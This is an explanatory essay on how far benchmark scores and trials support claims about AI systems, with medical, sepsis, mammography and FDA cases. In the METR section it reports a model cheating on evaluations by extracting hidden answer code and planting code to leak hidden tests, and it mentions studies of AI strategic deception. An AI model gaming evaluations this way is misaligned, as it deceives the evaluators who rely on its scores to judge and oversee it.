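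The main case study is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If a developer claims only that its system can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those subjects, the claim matches almost exactly what the test measured, and the main concerns are content and external validity. Experts wrote the questions, which supports content validity, but their choice of topics may have left out parts of a field.

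A claim about scientific questions in general also needs criterion validity, for instance a correlation with real graduate exams. The paper that introduced GPQA contains no evidence that scores predict later performance. If the developer claims that its system has a general ability to reason, construct validity is crucial. The same paper does not show whether a high score comes from reasoning or from remembered facts. The same score therefore gives weaker support to a broader claim.

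Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief by four of the same researchers, reduces this to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. High accuracy in arithmetic is good evidence that a program can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

The framework applies to claims of danger too. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses it to grade 19 studies of properties that could help AI systems escape human control, such as strategic deception. None of the studies reached high external validity, often because the experiments took place in artificial settings. Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence and not a probability. A contrived experiment gives only limited evidence about ordinary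 use, whether or not it finds deception. Uuk and colleagues add that realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly.

### How often benchmarks come with evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often benchmark makers supply evidence of validity. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189 papers, and a language model cut these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

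Of the papers, 78.2% defined the property they wanted to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning the property, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. About 59% of all the papers therefore had a contested definition or none at all (0.218 + 0.782 × 0.478). Evidence of construct validity was present in 53.4% of the papers, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

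The reviewers were not especially demanding. They accepted as evidence a suggestion by authors that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. However, the percentages are approximate because the coding was only moderately consistent. When second reviewers recoded 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

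In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) conclude that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading because they lack evidence of construct validity. This conclusion is stronger than the review's. A benchmark may still measure what its makers say it measures even if they never justified that claim, but users have less reason to believe it.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school maths problems, a generally valid test of primary-school maths. However, models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because some of the originals were in their training data, a problem called contamination. Bean and colleagues are also wary of treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

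A test can be unrepresentative even without contamination. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a school mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so the questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model could do very well on them and still make mistakes with the larger numbers an accountant or engineer would give it.

### "It answers medical questions well, so patients can rely on it"

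Language models now get very high marks on the questions that doctors must answer to obtain a licence. It is tempting to go straight from there to the conclusion that patients can rely on them. Written out in Kane's manner, the argument has at least six steps:

1. The marks are correct.
2. The model would do about as well on other exam questions of the same kind.
3. A model that can answer exam questions can also judge a patient's case from a full written description.
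4. Patients give the model a good enough description.
5. Patients recognise the right advice in the reply and follow it.
6. They do better than they would have done without the model.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested most of this argument. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten invented scenarios, written as if the participant had the symptoms. Participants had to choose a level of care, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, had listed the relevant conditions.

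The researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups talked to a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers later gave the same scenarios directly to the models.

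| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | odds 1.76 times those of model users | no significant difference from model users |

To illustrate the odds in the last row, suppose one in three model users named a relevant condition, which is odds of 1:2. The control group's odds would then be 1.76:2, meaning about 47% named one. People did better on this measure without the models, and about equally well with or without them on the choice of care.

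The models mostly passed on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and given a full description of a case, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. But even on their own, they chose the right level of care only a little over half the time. The inference from exam questions to cases was therefore already weak for the question that probably matters most to a patient, whether to go to hospital.

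The large drops in naming relevant conditions came when participants used the models. During the conversations, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The average was about 69%, down from 95% without participants. Only about a third of the participants' final answers named a relevant condition. Steps 4 and 5 both failed, so step 6 failed too.

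Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in 7 of those the participant mentioned further symptoms later. Missing information did not explain every problem, however. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

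When a model mentioned the right condition, participants had trouble picking it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. In participants' final lists, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the suggestions.

An argument with many steps can end in a poor result even when each step is respectable, because small losses compound. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes a testing process that loses 30% of the valid signal at one stage, 20% at the next and 25% at the last, which leaves 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban offers this calculation as a rough bound, not a theorem, and it assumes that the stages fail independently.

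Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have revealed the same problem. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did well in different scenarios. Schmidt and Blatt argued on philosophical grounds that the user is part of the process, and in the exam comparisons above, including the user lowered the success rate by about 60 percentage points.

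The study has limits. The participants were not ill, the conditions were common, and the conversations took place between August and October 2024, with models that developers have since replaced. Newer models may well ask better questions and give clearer advice. A higher exam score wouldn't show that they do, because exam questions supply all the necessary symptoms and require no conversation with a worried person.

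### A score that fell at a new hospital

Sometimes a system is used for the same task in a different place. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records, supplied hospitals with a model that continually scored inpatients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment matters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published much evidence about how well it worked.

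Epic had reported an "area under the curve" between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so guessing would achieve 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

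At Michigan, the model flagged 33% of stays with sepsis and about 17% of stays without it, so an alert was only about 1.9 times as likely when the patient had sepsis. A doctor would have needed this likelihood ratio to interpret an alert, which raised the probability of sepsis from about 7% to about 12%.

The drop probably had causes besides the change of hospital. Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, and Epic's definition depended partly on when doctors had started to treat it. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Such a model can get credit for "predicting" a case that a doctor has already spotted. This is a problem of construct validity, and it could have existed at the original hospitals without showing in the score.

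Epic has since replaced this version. In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that the company had changed the model's definition of sepsis, made it less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures therefore don't show how well the current model performs. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model, so one hospital's results are weaker evidence of how well the model will work at another.

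### How scoring rules change the result

With current AI systems, the first step in Kane's argument, from answers to a score, can be the most fragile, even though it looks like the safest.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that even a simple percentage is an inference that depends on a theory. Averaging treats all questions as equally informative. Item response theory, used in many modern school tests, gives more weight to questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones. Suppose two systems each get 80 out of 100 questions right. One misses questions that strong and weak systems answer about equally often, and the other misses questions that usually only strong systems answer. Under many item response models, the first system has the higher ability. Jo and Wilson don't claim that either theory is correct, but they want evaluators to say which one they are using and why.

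The effect was much larger when METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR reports a "50% time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by the time a person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR estimates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

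GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it planted code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The result depended on what METR did with such attempts:

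| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The numbers are so far apart because they depend on how testers count cheating. Suppose the model attempts one long task ten times. It solves the task three times without cheating, fails three times without cheating, and succeeds by cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers drop the attempts that involved cheating (three out of six), and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so this task is beyond the horizon under the first rule, exactly on it under the second, and well within it under the third.

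How to score attempts in which the model cheated depends on the claim being made. A manager who wants software that works should count cheating as failure, because a program that only finds the answer key is useless to her. Someone who worries about what the model could do by breaking rules may want to count it as success. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others. It also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

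METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

Faulty tests can distort a score even when the system works correctly. SWE-bench Verified, for some time a standard programming benchmark, gives a model real software problems and runs automatic tests on its solutions. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, partly because of contamination and partly because the tests rejected correct work, as it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests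 that marked working solutions as wrong. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so some of the remaining failures were probably correct solutions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Five months later, in July 2026, it published an audit of that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the tasks were broken. NeuronFeed, a news aggregator, counts 731 public tasks and lists four kinds of fault, including tests so strict that they require particular implementation details. OpenAI sells coding models and has an interest in blaming their failures on the test, but the finding was also embarrassing because OpenAI had recommended this benchmark.

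If 30% of a test's tasks are broken, a score could reflect a wide range of ability. A model that scores 60% could have solved as few as 43% of the sound tasks (30 of every 70), if it passed every broken one, or as many as 86% (60 of every 70), if it failed every broken one. Faults in a test can raise a system's score. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline booking benchmark, presumably because leaving the booking alone was often the right outcome.

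### Can a flawed test still rank systems?

Defenders of benchmarks reasonably reply to much of this that a benchmark may show which of two systems is better even if nobody should take its score literally. A bathroom scale that reads 3 kg too high still ranks the members of a family correctly by weight. Salaudeen and colleagues partly agree, noting that a new training method that improves results on several benchmarks tends to improve results on new tasks as well. They also insist that a test that fails to measure reasoning can still support a more modest claim.

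However, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that comparisons need a high degree of validity too, and that putting two systems through the same procedure does not guarantee it. A scale that adds 3 kg to everyone still ranks people correctly because the error is the same for each person. Suppose system A solves 80% of sound programming tasks and system B solves 60%, but 30% of the tasks in a benchmark are broken. If both systems fail all the broken tasks, A scores 56% and B scores 42%, so the order is still right, though the gap has shrunk. But if B saw the expected solutions to the broken tasks in training and passes all of them, it scores 72% and appears clearly better than A.

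According to Transformer, under METR's usual rule, which does not count cheating as success, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about the same as that of Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and shorter than that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If cheating had counted as success for GPT-5.6 Sol alone, it would have appeared to be far ahead of Opus.

One system can also outscore another by chance. If two systems score 82% and 80% on 500 questions each, and the results are independent, the standard error of the difference (roughly how much it would typically vary by chance) is about 2.5 percentage points, so a 2-point gap is no reason to prefer either system. Most of the benchmark papers in the 2025 review did not give readers the information they would need to notice this.

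The reply therefore supports the claim that one system does better than another on tasks like those in the test, provided that the gap is larger than chance would explain and the test's faults affect both systems about equally. It also supports using benchmarks to draw up a shortlist. For example, a hospital choosing among ten products can sensibly try the three highest scorers first.

Ranking first on a test does not show that a product is good enough to rely on, because all the products tested may be poor. Nor does the ranking show which product would be best at a different job. In the study of patients, Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming relevant conditions when it had the full scenario, and Command R+ was the worst. In conversation with real people, however, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often. The margins of error in the conversations were about 6 percentage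 points, so the second ranking may be partly luck. Even so, a hospital that chose a model by the first ranking would have had no good reason to expect that ranking to hold for its patients.

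## How the cost of error sets the amount of evidence needed

A program that is right 90% of the time is good enough to pick tonight's film but far too unreliable to set the dose of a dangerous drug, where a mistake would do much more harm. Testers therefore cannot say whether a system is good enough until someone has decided what people will use it for and how much harm its errors would do.

### Inductive risk

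Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when one accepts a claim on incomplete evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument about it in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore judge that the remaining risk of error is tolerable.
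4. How much risk is tolerable depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
5. How bad it would be is a value judgement, and often an ethical one.
6. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. An inspector could have equally strong evidence for both and reasonably accept only the claim about the buckles.

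Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). In his view, scientists should work out how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide how to act on it, because people use the same hypothesis for many decisions and a mistake does more harm in some than in others. In an example close to his own, the evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus might be strong enough to justify giving it to laboratory animals but not to children. A scientist who "accepts" that the batch is safe has to guess who will receive it. Reporting a probability avoids that guess, because a vet and a paediatrician can each judge whether it is high enough for their patients.

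Rudner had anticipated this objection and argued that a scientist who reports a probability also accepts a claim, namely that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that being 95% confident of something is not the same as accepting a hypothesis about one's confidence. His answer works for a person's private degree of belief, but less well for a published figure, such as a 2% error rate for a medical program, because that is a factual claim and may be wrong.

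Heather Douglas strengthened the reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by showing that scientists take such risks long before they reach a conclusion. She examined research on whether dioxins cause cancer, in which pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat liver at different times disagreed about which ones showed cancer. If pathologists count the doubtful slides as cancer, dioxin looks more dangerous than if they don't. Any probability that scientists later calculate depends on those decisions. The same happens when doctors label scans to test an AI system, because the system's measured error rate depends partly on how they label the doubtful scans.

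Jeffrey's division of labour is still attractive for AI where it is possible. A program that reports a 70% probability of cancer lets the doctor weigh the costs of error herself. If it reports only "yes", the developer has already weighed missed cancers against false alarms by choosing a cut-off. The probability helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of cases given that figure turn out to be cancer. Nobody independent has checked this for an unvalidated system. Rudner and Jeffrey both accepted that the person who acts must consider the cost of error, which is the point that matters most for reliance.

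### Do the stakes change what counts as reliable?

Schmidt and Blatt make the stronger claim that the moral stakes help determine whether a process counts as reliable at all. They support this with a well-known pair of examples from the theory of knowledge. A man drives to his bank on a Friday to deposit a cheque, sees long queues, and goes home because he remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. He is right, although the bank could have changed its hours. In one version missing the deposit would cost him a small fine, and in the other it would be disastrous. Many people are inclined to say that he knows the bank will be open only when the stakes are low, even though his evidence is the same in both versions.

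Philosophers call the idea behind this verdict pragmatic encroachment. Schmidt and Blatt argue that, if this idea is correct, a process needs a higher rate of true beliefs to count as reliable for medical diagnosis than for trivial uses. It may also need separate limits for false positives and false negatives, and for different social groups. Anyone who vouches for the process also needs more thorough reasons. They want a very high rate of true beliefs for the rescue robot that maps radiation, because a false belief about where the radiation is could put the public and the emergency crew in extreme danger.

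Opponents hold that knowledge depends only on things like truth and evidence. They think the man knows just as much in both versions but has a better reason to check in the second. Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge this debate and make their conclusion conditional on its outcome. Whichever side is right, a hospital should demand a better record before it lets a program set doses than before it lets the program suggest films for the waiting room. It seems simpler to treat reliability as a rate that doesn't change with the stakes, and to say that higher stakes raise the rate needed for reliance.

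### A threshold for acting

Schmidt and Blatt do not say how high the rate should be. Elementary decision theory gives an answer if one can estimate what is at stake. Let p be the probability that an output is correct, B the benefit of acting on it if it is correct, and H the harm of acting on it if it is wrong. Both B and H are differences from what would happen if the user did not act. The average gain from acting is p × B − (1 − p) × H, and acting is worthwhile if this is more than zero:

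p × B > (1 − p) × H

p × (H + B) > H

p > H/(H + B)

For a film recommendation, the harm H of a wasted evening may be about equal to the benefit B of a good one, which puts the threshold at 1/2. For a powerful drug, if a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as the right dose does good, then H = 99B and the threshold is 99/100. Following a program that is right for 95 patients out of 100 would then bring 95 units of benefit and 5 × 99 = 495 units of harm. At 99 out of 100, benefit and harm are equal, so the program is worth following only if it is right more often than that. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 trials without an error to support that claim.

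The same output can justify one action but not another. When the hypothetical screening program in the first section flagged someone, that person's probability of disease rose to about 15%. If the harm of an unnecessary second scan is a twentieth of the benefit of a useful one, a scan is justified when the probability of disease is above 1/21, or about 5%, so the patient should have it. If the harm of an unnecessary operation is three times the benefit of a needed one, the threshold for operating is 75%, and 15% is far too low.

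The threshold can also be very low. A fire alarm that is false nine times out of ten is still worth obeying, because leaving the building takes a few minutes and staying in a fire may be fatal. People can reasonably leave without believing there is a fire. Schmidt and Blatt's minimum for reliability is that true beliefs must outnumber false ones, which is sensible for believing an output but too strict for acting on one.

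The formula requires a common scale for harms and benefits as different as a death and a shorter waiting list, and people disagree about such scales. It also adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. A hospital that saves money by using a program whose errors harm its patients can satisfy the inequality and still treat those patients unfairly. The formula also needs p to be the probability that this particular output is correct, which may differ from the system's average accuracy.

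### Compared with what?

Because H and B are differences from the alternative, the threshold depends on what the alternative is. In an invented example, a sailor has been poisoned on a ship far from port, and a program suggests a dose of the antidote. He has an 80% chance of dying without treatment, 10% with the right dose and 95% with a wrong one. If nobody on board has medical training, the alternative is no treatment, so the right dose lowers his risk by 70 percentage points and a wrong dose raises it by 15. The threshold is then 15/(15 + 70), or about 18%, so even a rather bad program would be worth following.

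If the ship also has a doctor who gets the dose right 90% of the time, the sailor's risk of dying under her care is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 95% = 18.5%. A right dose from the program now lowers the risk by only 8.5 points, while a wrong one raises it by 76.5. The threshold becomes 76.5/85, or exactly 90%, which is the doctor's own accuracy. Whenever someone must follow either a program or a person, and their mistakes are equally harmful, the program has to be right more often than the person.

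An AI system does not have to be perfect, because the people who do the same work make mistakes too. In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. If a health authority required an AI system to detect 95%, it would be demanding far more than its own staff achieve, and women would miss out on any system that improved detection but fell short of 95%.

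Demanding too much evidence can therefore lead to deaths, as can demanding too little. Suppose a program would save 100 lives a year if it works and cause 300 deaths a year if it doesn't, so that using it saves lives on average only if the probability that it works is above 75%. Experts put that probability at 80%. If a health service starts using the program at once, it saves 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 lives a year on average, or 100 over five years. If it instead spends the first year on a trial that establishes whether the program works, it can use the program for the other four years only if it does. This saves 4 × 0.8 × 100 = 320 lives on average, so the trial is well worth the delay.

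If the experts had been 99% sure from the start, immediate use would save 480 lives on average over the five years. Waiting for the trial would save 396, which is 84 fewer, because the trial would rarely change the decision. Both calculations assume that without a trial nobody would notice the program failing. If doctors would notice quickly, the case for starting early is stronger.

### Relying on a system in stages

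A hospital can start by using a new AI system where a wrong output does no harm, then rely on it more as evidence accumulates.

The usual starting point is a retrospective test, in which researchers run the system on old cases whose outcomes they already know. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes such a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The researchers followed the women's records for 39 months so they could count cancers the original radiologists had missed. The system caught 54.1% of the cancers, while the first radiologist to read each mammogram caught 43.7%. The system correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, compared with 95.2% for the first radiologist, a difference within the 5% margin the researchers had allowed. A test like this is quick and cannot hurt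 anyone, but it cannot show how radiologists would react to the system's advice.

In silent running, the system processes new cases while staff continue to make their decisions without it. The same researchers did this at 12 sites with 9,266 cases. The system worked technically, but the new data differed enough from the old that the researchers had to reset the score at which it would flag a mammogram. If the hospitals had relied on the system straight after the retrospective test, they would have used the wrong cut-off on real patients.

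The next stage is supervised use, in which professionals see the output and can overrule it. This lowers H. If a pharmacist would catch 80% of the harm from wrong doses, the harm in the drug example falls from 99 times the benefit to about 20 times, and the threshold drops from 99% to about 95%. This calculation holds only if the supervision works. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) describes a drug manufacturer that used an AI tool to write its product specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found gaps in how the company had validated its processes. Company representatives allegedly said they were unaware of the problem because the AI had not flagged the requirements. If so, they were relying on the tool to tell them what to check when they should have been checking the tool.

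A randomised trial then compares outcomes with and without the system. If the results are good, the hospital can move to routine use, but it should keep monitoring and decide in advance what would make it stop using the system. For example, a hospital that expects an error rate of 1% could have specialists recheck 1,000 random outputs a month and suspend the system if they find 20 or more errors. If the true rate stays at 1%, chance alone will trigger a suspension in about one month in 300. If the rate rises to 3%, the hospital has about a 98% chance of suspending the system within a month. Choosing the number in advance matters because the hospital will be tempted to explain errors away once it has paid for the system and reorganised its staff around it.

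Some uses don't need all five stages. A film recommender can go straight to public release, while a system that could kill thousands of people in one failure may never be suitable for a randomised trial.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which took place within Sweden's public breast screening programme, is one of the fullest examples of a randomised trial of an AI system. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues reported its main result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

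Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two equal groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the standard practice. In the other group, a program called Transpara first scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also helped the radiologists look for cancers. Because the assignment was random, the groups should have differed only slightly, and by chance, in age, health and everything else. Any difference in outcomes too large for chance to explain is therefore due to how the mammograms were read.

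The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Counting them reveals many failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, because if radiologists wrongly cleared a woman in 2022, doctors may well diagnose her cancer by 2024. Waiting for these diagnoses is also why the main result took so long.

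| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The figures for cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, which also reports that the AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. That is a considerable benefit in itself, since many screening programmes are short of radiologists.

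MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening would not increase interval cancers by more than a chosen margin of 20% compared with standard screening. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial succeeded because the upper end was below 1.20. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, though readers could easily get that impression from headlines about a 12% reduction.

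The margin is a clear case of inductive risk, because researchers cannot determine the right margin by statistics. At the control group's rate, 20% more interval cancers would mean about 35 extra cases for every 100,000 women screened. The researchers judged this much uncertainty tolerable given the possible benefits. If they had chosen a margin of 10%, the same data would have failed the test, because 1.18 is above 1.10.

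The researchers also checked for harm before the trial ended. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive. The difference in cancers found was not yet statistically significant, but there was no sign that detection had got worse.

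### What the trial leaves unproved

The MASAI trial provides strong evidence about one version of a program working with radiologists in Sweden. At least one radiologist read each mammogram, so the trial provides no direct evidence about the program reading alone. It also doesn't separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from the effect of the detection support, because the AI group had both. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, quotes Gommers as saying that the results potentially justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

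The importance of the extra cancers is also unclear. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) gives about 80.5%. It rises when radiologists find more cancers at screening, even if none of the additional cancers would ever have caused symptoms. Finding such cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to needless treatment. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had about 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 1.2 must correspond to cancers in the control group that nobody had found within two years. Some of those cancers will appear at a later screening, and some may never do any harm.

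The European panel regards the benefit as probably genuine because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next rounds of screening should provide better evidence, because if AI mainly finds dangerous cancers earlier, radiologists should then find fewer of them in the AI group. Nobody has shown that the women in the AI group will live longer, and Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that studies of future rounds and of cost-effectiveness are still necessary.

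These gaps also make it hard to estimate the harm from waiting for the result. In a programme that screens 100,000 women a year, a difference of 1.4 per 1,000 means about 140 more cancers found at screening each year. Some of those women would have benefited from earlier treatment, but it would be wrong to count 140 lives lost for each year of delay.

The program has changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). It is probably at least as good, but the evidence is retrospective.

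*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one specific configuration, not about AI in general. This workshop paper deals mainly with general-purpose systems such as chatbots, which are harder to test in trials. The developer may update the model halfway through, and people in the control group may use a chatbot on their own phones, which would make the groups more alike and hide a real effect. The guidelines also set a stricter statistical standard, a p-value below 0.005, for new claims about cause and effect. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. MASAI's result for sensitivity had a p-value of 0.031, which meets the usual standard of 0.05 but not this one. Which standard to use again depends on how harmful an error would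 be.

### FDA's seven steps

Regulators have begun to turn these ideas into procedures. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guide for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. It does not cover the use of AI to discover drugs or to save office work. Its aim is to establish a model's credibility, which FDA defines as trust in the model's performance for a particular use, based on evidence. There are seven steps:

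1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence the company will use with it.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

The third step, assessing model risk, determines how demanding the rest should be. Model risk combines model influence, which is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be. The FDA illustrates both factors with two hypothetical drugs.

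Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after taking it. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home. The decision would depend only on the model, so the model's influence is high. The consequence of an error is also high, because a participant wrongly classified as low-risk could have the reaction at home without proper treatment. The model risk is therefore high.

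Drug B comes in vials, and a model checks pictures of every vial for the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high here too. But the company also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the model's influence is low, and FDA rates the model risk as medium.

For a high-risk model, FDA may ask for full details of the model, its training data and its testing, and expects stricter performance criteria. The test data should be independent of the data used to develop the model, for example from a different clinical trial or health system. If people will work with the model, the company should test the people and the model together. Schmidt and Blatt also want this joint testing.

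FDA gives no numerical thresholds, but the formula can illustrate one. Suppose that for Drug A a reaction at home would be 999 times as bad as a night in hospital. A participant should then go home only if her chance of avoiding the reaction is above 99.9%. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take about 3,000 participants whom the model had classed as low-risk, with no reactions among them, and few drug trials are that large.

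If the evidence falls short at the seventh step, a company can still test more rigorously, add training data, change the type of model or introduce safeguards. It can also reduce the model's influence by using other evidence alongside it. For Drug A, a doctor could review each participant before sending her home, and a nurse could telephone her that evening to check on her. Reducing the model's influence this way resembles supervised use and lets a company begin with less evidence about the model.

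The matrix of influence and consequence doesn't account for the benefits of using a model or the drawbacks of going without it. FDA weighs benefits against risks when it assesses drugs, but a company that followed only the seven steps could spend years perfecting a model that was already better than the method it would replace.

FDA also recommends monitoring models that stay in use, such as those in drug manufacturing, and repeating parts of the assessment when a change affects performance. A company should plan how often to check a model and what would trigger a new test.

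None of this is binding. FDA issued the document in January 2025 as a draft for comment, and even a final version would only make recommendations. The US health department's database still listed it as a draft in late July 2026, and no final version appears to have followed by mid-November. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the departures of FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and its chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, had raised doubts about the agency's plans for AI, although the acting commissioner called AI a top priority. The basic approach also has support outside the United States. FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, ten principles drawn up with the European Medicines Agency, includes a risk-based approach and a clear context of use, but it does not specify how much evidence is enough for a given risk. To find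 out, a company has to ask FDA about its own model, and the agency strongly encourages companies to ask early.

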